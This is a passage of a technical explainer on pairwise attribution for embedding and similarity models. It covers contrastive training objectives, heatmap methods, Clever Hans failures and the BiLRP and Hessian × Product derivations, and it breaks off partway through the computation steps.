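# Second-order attribution for similarity and embedding models

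## Embeddings, similarity scores and attribution

Second-order attribution, also called pairwise attribution, is a family of methods for explaining why a neural network gives two inputs a high or low similarity score. The inputs may be two photographs, two sentences, or a photograph and a caption. A network called an encoder turns each input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a short formula compares the two vectors. The result is a single number, so a reader can't tell from it which part of one input matched which part of the other. Second-order attribution divides that number among pairs of parts, one from each input. A reader can then see, for example, that "doctor" in one sentence and "physician" in the other account for most of the score.

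Much software relies on similarity scores. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, list semantic search, topic modelling and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a similarity search has found. They also note that a high score between two texts can reflect shared meaning or merely shared words, and that users can't tell which from the score alone.

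### Encoders and similarity scores

The vector that an encoder produces for an input is the input's embedding. For a text, the network first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. It then refines these vectors layer by layer and usually averages them at the end, so that texts of any length yield embeddings of the same size. Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of an input $x$, and suppose it has $h$ entries. The simplest similarity score is the dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results:

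$$y(x,x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$$

The cosine is the dot product of the two embeddings after each is scaled to length one. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling one embedding doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine.

A Siamese encoder uses the same network for both inputs, which makes sense when both are images or both are sentences. A dual encoder uses a separate network for each input. CLIP, OpenAI's model for comparing images with texts, needs a dual encoder. Its two networks output vectors of the same size so that their dot product is defined.

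In either design, the two inputs do not meet until the final dot product. A cross-encoder instead reads both inputs together and outputs a score directly. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) gives speed as the practical reason for keeping the inputs apart. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences with BERT, a widely used language model, as a cross-encoder takes 49,995,000 passes through the model, or about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Embedding each sentence once takes about five seconds, and comparing the embeddings takes another hundredth of a second.

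The Siamese encoder is faster but can be less accurate. Reimers and Gurevych also tested both designs on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, training on two topics and testing on the third. The cross-encoder's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for the Siamese encoder. They think the cross-encoder did better because it can compare the two sentences word by word, whereas the Siamese encoder has to place each sentence in the vector space separately.

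### Training objectives

Nobody writes down by hand what an encoder should count as similar. The training objective settles it, often indirectly.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, trained SimCLR on images without labels. The procedure makes two altered views of every image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. It then trains the network to pick out, for each view, the other view of the same image from among all the views in the batch. With $N$ images there are $2N$ views, and the loss for a matching pair $(i,j)$ is

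$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the vector for view $i$ and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from the right one. Training of this sort, which pulls matching items together and pushes the others apart, goes by the name of contrastive learning.

A network can use any feature for this task that survives the alterations and differs between images, whether or not a person would care about it. Chen and colleagues suspected that a network trained only on crops would use colour as a shortcut, because two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution and colour histograms alone suffice to tell images apart. Strengthening the colour distortion from one-eighth of its default level to the default raised the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the embeddings from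 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change slightly lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels.

Barlow Twins, from Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, also starts from two altered views of each image, always cropped, but it does without the comparison against other images. It computes a matrix $C$ whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch, between entry $i$ of one view's vector and entry $j$ of the other's. The loss pushes this matrix towards the identity:

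$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The left-hand sum makes the vectors insensitive to the alterations. The right-hand sum keeps different entries from carrying the same information, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs that they collected from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. The batch size was 32,768, and the only image augmentation was a random square crop. This objective encourages CLIP to encode anything in an image that helps identify its caption, including printed words. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP learns to read text in images during this training.

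Sentence transformers are pretrained language models fine-tuned on pairs or triples of sentences. Sentence-BERT uses two copies of BERT with shared weights and averages the token vectors to get each sentence's embedding. Reimers and Gurevych use three training objectives, depending on the data. The first fits the cosine between two embeddings to human similarity ratings. The second, for triples, requires an anchor sentence to be closer to a related sentence than to an unrelated one by some margin. The third, used for the general-purpose models, trains a classifier on the two embeddings and their difference, using about a million sentence pairs labeled contradiction, entailment or neutral.

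Training does not always optimise the cosine that a user later computes. CLIP's training does, but Sentence-BERT's classification objective does not use the cosine, which is computed only after training. SimCLR and Barlow Twins apply their losses to the output of a small extra network. Users normally discard this network and compare the vectors from the layer before it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, use these objectives to explain differences in what the image encoders match. A person in the middle of a photograph remains in most crops, so detecting the person is enough to solve the SimCLR and Barlow Twins tasks, while text and faces help CLIP match a picture to its caption. The explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different images from the other two, so comparing the finished models does not isolate the effect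 of the objective. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

### Attribution for a classifier

Methods for explaining similarity grew out of methods for explaining classifiers. A classifier takes one input, such as an image, and returns a number $f(x)$ for a class, such as "horse". First-order attribution assigns each part of the input a number $R_i$, its contribution to $f(x)$, usually shown as a heatmap. Many methods are designed so that the contributions add up to the output, $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$, a property called conservation.

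Dividing the output among the features is easy for a linear model, since the output is a sum of weights times feature values. For a deep network, many different divisions satisfy conservation, the requirement that the parts sum to the output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term. The parts sum correctly, but they all have the same sign as the output, so no pixel could count as evidence against the prediction.

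Gradient × Input carries the linear recipe over to networks by using the derivative in place of the weight:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Attributing an output to features by its gradient takes little compute, but it can fail badly. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the derivative at 2 is zero and the only feature, $x$, gets no credit.

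Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Bach and colleagues introduced, avoids the derivative of the whole network. It starts with the output value and hands it back one layer at a time. If neuron $k$ holds relevance $R_k$, each neuron $i$ in the layer below receives a share in proportion to what it fed into $k$, and neuron $i$ adds up the shares from all the neurons it feeds:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_{h} a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

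Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. Suppose $k$ has relevance 6 and two inputs, which contributed 4 and −1. The contributions sum to 3, so the inputs receive relevance 8 and −2. The total is still 6, and the input with the negative contribution gets a negative share. Repeating this step down to the pixels produces the heatmap. The formula becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so practical versions of LRP modify it.

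Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP on other grounds. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different internal wiring, and LRP may then explain them differently, because its shares follow the wiring. Gradients depend only on the function. Their own method, integrated gradients, keeps the gradient but averages it along a straight line from a reference input $\tilde{x}$, such as a black image, to the real one:

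$$R_i = (x_i-\tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\tilde{x}+\alpha(x-\tilde{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is one-half and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, as it should be. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, which is conservation relative to the reference input. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and each point requires one gradient computation.

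Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Starting from the reference input, one switches the parts to their real values one after another and records how much the output changes when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ parts:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - f(B_i^{\pi})\right]$$

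Here $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $f$ of a set is the output with only the parts in that set switched on. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its widely used method, SHAP, on these values. The exact average is infeasible to compute for large inputs, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts. Some inputs with only some parts switched on may also look nothing like the network's training data.

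These methods can disagree even when each satisfies its stated properties. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two of them on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with the reference at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from the reference to the input. Shapley values give each feature one-half, because the output rises only once both features have changed from their reference values to their input values. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Each method is provably the only one with a certain set of desirable properties, but the sets differ, so the proofs do not settle which attribution is right.

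### The Clever Hans effect

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to cues its trainer unknowingly gave through body language. In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect is a correct prediction based on an irrelevant feature.

The standard example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was an older kind of model that summarises local image features in a Fisher vector. Both recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector model they highlighted the lower left corner, where about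 a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag that nobody had noticed.

A heatmap only suggests such a dependence, so the researchers tested it by editing the images. Removing the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's decision for "horse" but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy had not revealed this dependence because the test pictures carried the same tags as the training pictures.

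The deep network was also flawed, in that it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the image border. Software had added this padding to make the pictures square, and in aeroplane images it mostly continued a plain blue sky. Manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had not revealed the flaw. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only when they grouped large numbers of heatmaps automatically and looked at the unusual clusters.

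An encoder can make the same kind of mistake when it correctly rates two images as similar but for the wrong reason, such as a logo that both happen to contain. The fault then lies in a match between the two inputs.

### From single parts to pairs

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues first explained such matches in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), because they wanted to check a model that compared scanned tables from historical astronomy books. They started from the fact that, for a linear encoder, the dot product is already a sum over pairs of features, one from each input. Their method, BiLRP, extends LRP to obtain such a sum for deep networks. Integrated Jacobians, a later method, obtains a similar sum using the ideas behind integrated gradients.

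Other work looks at pairs of features within one input. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) apply integrated gradients to its own output to measure how much one feature affects the importance of another. The method is called Integrated Hessians because the Hessian is the table of a function's second derivatives. On the sentence "this movie was not bad", a pretrained language network predicted a positive sentiment, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network, which got the sentence wrong, showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Eberle and colleagues note that Integrated Hessians reduces to their baseline, Hessian × Product, for a certain class of similarity models.

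"Second-order" in all this work refers to second derivatives or, more loosely, to terms that involve two features at once. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) uses the phrase in an unrelated sense, for the influence a single neuron has on the output through later attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the network. In a 12-layer CLIP image encoder, the neurons with sizeable effects of this kind were in fairly late layers, and each had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. The analysis follows effects through one encoder and does not divide a similarity score among pairs of parts.

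## Deciding whether a similarity score needs a pairwise explanation

If a CLIP image encoder divides a photograph into 196 patches and the caption has 30 tokens, the pair matrix has 5,880 entries, one for each patch-token pair. A heatmap over the same photograph has 196 numbers and takes far less effort to compute and read. A pair matrix is therefore worth the effort only for questions you can't answer with a heatmap.

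### Choosing what to explain

Unlike a classifier's outputs, the entries of an embedding have no labels. The user has to reduce the embedding to a single number before applying any first-order method.

One candidate is a single coordinate of the embedding, but Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, point out that there is no principled way to choose which one. They also trained 120 networks on handwritten digits and 120 on simple shapes, pushing each coordinate to track a separate property of the image, such as position or size. The heatmaps for individual coordinates were hard to interpret. One coordinate responded to the interior of one square but only to the edges of a similar square, and several coordinates often responded to the same region. Stronger pressure towards separate properties made the heatmaps slightly less alike for digits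 but more alike for shapes, probably because a shape's position and size both show at its edges. Even an interpretable coordinate would account for only one of the $h$ terms in the dot product.

Another candidate is the length of the embedding. Crabbé and van der Schaar's label-free importance holds the original embedding fixed and explains its dot product with the embedding of an altered input $\tilde{x}$:

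$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(\tilde{x}) \rangle$$

When $\tilde{x} = x$, the dot product of the two embeddings is the squared length of the embedding. If the underlying heatmap method satisfies conservation, the contributions add up to that squared length minus a constant baseline. In tests on three encoders, including a SimCLR network, masking the pixels with the highest scores moved the embedding much further than masking random pixels.

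Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, use the cosine instead. Their method hides random parts of an image, compares each masked version's embedding with the original embedding, and scores pixel $(i,j)$ as

$$\bar{R}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x \odot M_n))\, M_{n,ij}$$

where $M_n$ is the $n$-th mask, with values near 1 where the image stays visible, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel scores highly if the embedding stays close to the original whenever that pixel is visible. The spread of the cosines also gives an uncertainty for each pixel. Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks and put the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their own bound, however, gives about 0.03 for that number of masks, and an error of 0.01 would take roughly 26,500. *REPEAT* (2024) derives a bound that requires fewer masks, and it changes the uncertainty estimate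 to ask whether a pixel is important at all.

Both methods explain an input's similarity to itself and leave out all other inputs. A logo may change an image's embedding a lot but contribute nothing to that image's similarity with a particular second image. Even for a single image, the explanation can highlight too many features to be useful. *Contrastive learning of extragalactic stellar streams* (2026) describes a gradient heatmap meant to show whether an encoder for galaxy images relied on tidal features, the faint debris of galaxies pulled apart by gravity. The heatmap for a single image could not settle this because it also highlighted many other features.

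The remaining candidate is the similarity to a fixed second input. With $x'$ held constant, $y(x,x')$ depends on $x$ alone, and any first-order method applies. Researchers have run integrated gradients on similarity scores this way, so *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that the method is not applicable to dual encoders because their scores arise from interactions between the inputs. However, the resulting heatmap doesn't show which part of $x'$ each highlighted part of $x$ matched.

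### What a heatmap with a fixed second input can answer

Often nobody needs to know which part of $x'$ was responsible for the score. Someone who searches a photo library for "dog" only needs to know which part of a photograph made it a match, because the query $x'$ is a single word.

Grad-ECLIP, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, answers this for CLIP. It works on the last attention layer of the image encoder, where each patch $i$ offers a vector $v_i$ to the final embedding. The gradient of the image-text score gives a weight $w_c$ to each entry $c$ of these vectors, and a softened attention weight $\lambda_i$ gives the importance of each patch:

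$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\right)$$

For one photograph, Grad-ECLIP's heatmap for "holding" was strongest around a person's hands, and its heatmap for "standing" was strongest around the legs. Applied to the text encoder, the same procedure scores the words of a caption for a fixed image. Because of its ReLU, Grad-ECLIP can't show that a patch lowered the score.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, later improved on Grad-ECLIP's accuracy. Their method groups similar patches into clusters, blocks the encoder's attention to one cluster at a time, and records how far the similarity to the text falls. To compare methods, they removed pixels from ImageNet photographs, starting with those each method ranked most important, and averaged CLIP's classification accuracy over the course of the removal. A lower average indicates a better ranking.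 Their method averaged 0.181 and Grad-ECLIP 0.246.

They then used the heatmaps to check a benchmark of animal photographs. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the benchmark's "easy" set and 46.6% of its "hard" set, and the benchmark's designers explained the gap by unusual backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues compared the heatmaps with outlines of the animals and found that the background received nearly the same share of the attribution in both sets, 6.23% and 7.26%. Heatmaps were enough here because the text was only a class name and the question was only about the image.

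The fixed input need not be a single item. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose a corpus $\mathcal{C}$ of examples and a contrasting set $\mathcal{F}$, called the foil. They explain the difference between the input's average similarity to each:

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \cos(\phi(x),\phi(c)) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{F}} \cos(\phi(x),\phi(v))$$

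Lin and colleagues' method can explain what makes a picture look like a bee rather than a flower. They tested it on 50 bone X-rays by revealing the pixels of a blurred image in order of importance and tracking the predicted probability of the corpus class. When the X-ray belonged to the other class, that probability averaged 0.59 with their ordering, 0.33 with RELAX's and 0.41 with a random one. RELAX did worse than the random ordering because it finds the pixels that keep an image similar to itself, and here those pixels were evidence for the other class.

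Heatmaps for a fixed input are still used outside ordinary photographs. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies them to encoders that match places on Earth with images, holding the location fixed to show which parts of the image fit it. The method needs an uninformative input to subtract as noise. Every location is a valid input, so the study uses the north pole, which the training data rarely or never covers.

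Earlier work on image retrieval drew a heatmap for each of two images. *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models* (Zheng, Karanam and colleagues, 2020) weights each embedding entry by one minus the absolute difference between the two images' values for it, so values of 0.80 and 0.78 give a weight of 0.98. Each image's score is the weighted sum of its own entries, and the gradient of that score produces its heatmap. The heatmaps show where each image contains evidence for the match, but they do not link regions in one image to regions in the other.

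Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, masked parts of a query image and measured how its similarity to a reference image changed. A different reference can produce a different heatmap for the same query. They also tried masking both images, which gave worse heatmaps on fashion photographs. To suggest why, they give the example of two garments that match because both have a special button. Hiding one button lowers the score, but hiding both restores it, so the measurements conflict when used to estimate the importance of a single region.

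Plummer and colleagues also asked people to guess which of two images a model would rate as more similar to a third. On fashion photographs, accuracy fell from 66.0% without an explanation to 56.7% with heatmaps, even though everyone who saw the heatmaps called them helpful. On animal photographs, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 53.8%. Only 59 people took part, divided among seven versions of the test, so neither change is strong evidence. The ratings suggest that people's opinion of a heatmap is a poor measure of what they learned from it.

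Some questions about a similarity score can't be answered by pointing to regions alone. Plummer and colleagues give the example of a necklace that matches a ring because both are golden. Highlighting the necklace adds little, as the picture contains nothing else, and a pair matrix over regions would only add that the necklace matched the ring. They therefore attach an attribute, such as "golden", to each heatmap. For a white dress, they checked the attribute by recolouring the dress and recomputing the score.

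### Why similarity divides over pairs

The case for pairs is clearest for a linear encoder, $\phi(x) = Wx$, which is where Eberle and colleagues begin. Let $W_i$ be column $i$ of the matrix $W$. It is the vector that one unit of feature $i$ adds to the embedding, so $Wx = \sum_i x_i W_i$. Substituting this sum for each embedding and multiplying out gives

$$y(x,x') = \langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \Big\langle \sum_i x_i W_i,\ \sum_{i'} x'_{i'} W_{i'} \Big\rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_i, W_{i'} \rangle\, x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

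Each term contains one feature from each input. A pair contributes a lot when both features are present and $W$ sends them in similar directions. If both features are positive and $W$ sends them in opposed directions, the contribution is negative. No feature of $x$ has a contribution of its own, because the score is zero whenever $x'$ is zero. In a linear classifier, by contrast, every term belongs to one feature.

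Using the cosine divides every cell of the pair matrix by the same number, so the pattern stays the same. Adding a constant to the embedding, however, gives the score extra terms that depend on only one input, such as $\langle W_i, b \rangle x_i$ in the case $\phi(x) = Wx + b$, which Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019) work out in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*. These terms describe features that raise or lower the score no matter what the other input is, so they belong in a heatmap. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, cancel such terms by subtracting the scores that each input gets against an uninformative reference. For deep networks, the expansion is no longer exact algebra, and methods such as BiLRP have to construct the pair terms.

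### Two encoders with the same heatmaps

Suppose inputs have two features and $x = x' = (1,1)$. Model A leaves its input unchanged, so $W$ is the identity matrix and both embeddings are $(1,1)$. Model B has $W = (1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2})$, which adds the features, divides by $\sqrt{2}$, and outputs the single number $\sqrt{2}$ for each input. Both models give a similarity of 2.

With $x'$ fixed, the score is linear in $x$, and the contribution of feature $i$ is $R_i = x_i \langle W_i, Wx' \rangle$. For model A this is 1 for each feature. For model B it is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \times \sqrt{2}$, which is also 1. The heatmap is therefore (1, 1) for both models, and by symmetry the heatmap on $x'$ is the same. A more sophisticated heatmap method would not help, because Gradient × Input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all agree on a linear function when the reference input is zero. The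 pair matrices differ:

$$R^{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad R^{B} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Model A compares each feature only with the same feature in the other text, while model B adds up each text's features before comparing the totals. Suppose the features count the words "cat" and "dog". A text that contains only "cat" is (1, 0) and one that contains only "dog" is (0, 1). Model A gives this pair a score of 0. Model B gives it a score of 0.5 and a cosine of 1, the highest possible, because it keeps only the total word count. The off-diagonal cells of the pair matrices already contained the scores 0 and 0.5, but the heatmaps did not show this difference.

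Summing each row of either matrix gives the heatmap on $x$, and summing each column gives the heatmap on $x'$. Each heatmap accounts for the whole score of 2, so adding the two would count it twice. Moeller and colleagues use the same summation for CLIP, adding up the slices of the pair matrix for a few selected caption words to get a heatmap on the image for those words alone. Similar rules hold for other definitions of pairwise attribution. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) gives a rule for attributions obtained by applying a first-order method twice. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove one for a masking method, in which a part's first-order value is its own term plus a fixed fraction of its interactions.

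Nothing can reverse the summation. Every matrix of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-t & t \\ t & 1-t \end{pmatrix}$$

has the same row and column sums, with $t = 0$ for model A and $t = 0.5$ for model B. With $n$ parts in one input and $n'$ in the other, the two heatmaps leave $(n-1)(n'-1)$ numbers undetermined. For 196 patches and 30 tokens, that is 5,655 of the 5,880 cells.

Summation can also hide a region's effects completely. If a region adds 1 to the similarity score by matching one part of the other image and subtracts 1 by clashing with another, its heatmap value is 0, the same as for a region with no effect.

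Zhu and colleagues show how a pair of heatmaps can mislead. For two images of faces, the query's heatmap highlighted the eyes and mouth, but the retrieved image's heatmap highlighted only the eyes. When they broke down the value at the retrieved image's mouth by position in the query, they found a strong response to the query's mouth. A reader who saw only the heatmaps might conclude that the retrieved image's mouth played no part.

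The gap is easy to miss when the heatmaps look sensible. For the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", Grad-ECLIP highlighted the words "dog" and "frisbee" and the corresponding regions of the image. These heatmaps don't show whether each word matched its own object, because they would look the same if each word had matched both objects equally. In a test by Baniecki and colleagues on pictures with four objects, Grad-ECLIP did barely better than chance at telling such matches apart.

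A user can recover some of the missing information by recomputing the heatmap with an edited second input, for example with "dog" alone as the caption. For a linear encoder without a constant term, repeating this with each feature of $x'$ alone would recover the whole pair matrix. A deep text encoder may give "dog" a different vector on its own than in a sentence, so the result describes a slightly different comparison.

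### Matching the explanation to the question

A heatmap is enough to show how the parts of one input affect its similarity to the other input as a whole. Showing how a part of one input interacts with a part of the other requires a pair matrix.

| Question | Explanation | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of this image determine its embedding? | Label-free importance or RELAX | First |
| Which part of this image matters for this fixed query? | Heatmap with the query held fixed, such as Grad-ECLIP | First |
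| What makes this image more like one group than another? | Contrastive corpus attribution | First |
| Which word matched which region, or which region matched which? | Pair matrix | Second |
| Does this part have no effect, or do its matches and clashes cancel? | The part's row or column in the pair matrix | Second |
| Does the match depend on colour, shape or some other property? | Change the property and compute the score again | Neither alone |

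## Computing pairwise relevance with BiLRP

For a linear encoder, multiplying out the dot product gives the pair matrix exactly. Many deep encoders are piecewise linear, meaning the network multiplies its input by a matrix that changes only when the set of active neurons changes. Eberle and colleagues propose two methods that use this property. Their baseline, Hessian × Product, computes the pair matrix from the network's derivatives at the two inputs. BiLRP instead passes the similarity score back layer by layer, which makes it less sensitive to sudden jumps in those derivatives.

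Both methods are simplest for positively homogeneous encoders, which satisfy $\phi(tx) = t\,\phi(x)$ for every positive number $t$. Linear layers without biases, ReLUs, max-pooling, average-pooling and any stack of these layers have this property.

### Hessian × Product

A Taylor expansion rebuilds a function from its value at a reference point, its slopes there (the first-order terms), its curvatures (the second-order terms) and so on. Eberle and colleagues place the reference point at $(\delta x, \delta x')$, with both inputs shrunk almost to zero. Most of the expansion then vanishes:

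- The zero-order term is the score at the reference point, $\delta^2 y(x,x')$, which goes to zero with $\delta$.
- The first-order terms for $x$ contain the slopes $\sum_m \frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x_i}\,\phi_m(\delta x')$. The embedding of $\delta x'$ shrinks with $\delta$, so these terms go to zero too, as do those for $x'$.
- Second-order terms that join two features of the same input are zero because a piecewise linear encoder has no curvature within a piece. Higher-order terms are zero for the same reason.

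Only the terms with one feature from each input remain:

$$R_{ii'} = x_i\,x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}} = x_i\,x'_{i'} \sum_{m=1}^{h} \frac{\partial \phi_m(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial \phi_m(x')}{\partial x'_{i'}}$$

Shrinking an input doesn't change which ReLUs are active, so one can compute the derivatives at the original inputs. The terms add up exactly to the score. For a linear encoder without biases, the formula gives the same pair matrix as multiplying out the dot product.

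However, a derivative describes the network only while the same neurons stay active. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 0.01 at $x = (1, 1.99)$, and Gradient × Input assigns the two features 2 and −1.99. At $x = (1, 2.01)$ the neuron is off and both features get zero. Increasing $x_2$ by 0.02 therefore changes the output by only 0.01 but changes each feature's attribution by about 2.

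Pairing makes the jump larger, because each cell of the pair matrix multiplies a contribution from one input by a contribution from the other. If the second input is $(2,1)$, its features contribute 4 and −1 to the same neuron. When the neuron switches off, one cell drops from 8 to 0, although the neuron was adding only 0.03 to the similarity score. A deep network has thousands of neurons, and a small change in the input can switch many of them on or off.

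### The BiLRP rule

BiLRP assigns relevance to pairs of neurons, one from each input's pass through the network, starting at the embeddings. There, the pair $(m,m)$ has relevance $\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$, its term in the dot product, and pairs of different entries have zero relevance.

The method then moves this relevance down one layer at a time. Let $R_{kk'}$ be the relevance of a pair in some layer, and let $a_j$ and $a_{j'}$ be the activations in the layer below for $x$ and $x'$. For a linear layer followed by a ReLU, the rule is

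$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j\,a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{j,j'} a_j\,a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}\,R_{kk'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma w^{+}$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, and $w^{+}$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The user chooses $\gamma \geq 0$. With $\gamma = 1$, positive weights count double and negative weights stay as they are.

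A pair $(j,j')$ receives relevance only if both neurons are active, some pair $(k,k')$ in the layer above responds to them, and that pair has relevance of its own. Two neurons that both detect an eye can therefore receive a large share if later layers use eye features and the eye-related entries are large in both embeddings. They receive no relevance if only one photograph shows an eye.

The parameter $\gamma$ comes from deep Taylor decomposition, which applies the Taylor expansion to each layer separately. Eberle and colleagues approximate $R_{kk'}$ by the product of the two neurons' activations and a constant. They then look for a reference point at which both neurons are just about to switch off, since the zero-order and first-order terms vanish there. They search for it by lowering the activations in the layer below, lowering those with positive weights $1 + \gamma$ times as fast as the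 others. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, this search ends at $(0,0)$ if $\gamma = 0$ and at $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ if $\gamma = 1$. A positive $\gamma$ thus gives a reference point closer to the input.

The factor that Eberle and colleagues treat as constant depends on the activations. They show that it is approximately constant near the given input, so the approximation is reasonable, but the derivation does not prove that these shares are the right ones.

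For pooling layers and other positively homogeneous layers, the rule uses derivatives in place of weights:

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j\,a_{j'}\,[\nabla^2 a_k a_{k'}]_{jj'}}{\sum_{j,j'} a_j\,a_{j'}\,[\nabla^2 a_k a_{k'}]_{jj'}}\,R_{kk'}$$

In max-pooling, only the largest activation in each neighbourhood affects the output, so the pair of neurons with the largest activations receives all the relevance. In average-pooling, each neuron's share of the relevance is proportional to its activation.

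### One LRP pass per embedding entry

Applying the rule directly requires a table of all pairs of neurons in each layer, and the table's size grows with the square of the number of neurons. The first layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classification network, has 64 feature maps. For a 128 by 128 pixel image, that makes 1,048,576 neurons and about 1.1 trillion pairs.

The table is unnecessary because the rule never mixes the two inputs. The coefficient in front of $R_{kk'}$ is the product of a fraction that depends only on $x$ and a fraction that depends only on $x'$. The starting table at the top is a sum of $h$ products, one for each embedding entry, and so every table below it is also a sum of $h$ products:

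$$R_{kk'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{km}\,R_{k'm}, \qquad R_{jm} = \sum_k \frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_{l} c_{lk}}\,R_{km}$$

Here $c_{jk} = a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})$ is what neuron $j$ contributes to neuron $k$, and $l$ runs over all the neurons in the same layer as $j$. The formula on the right is ordinary LRP with modified weights, applied to a single embedding entry. The computation therefore has three steps:

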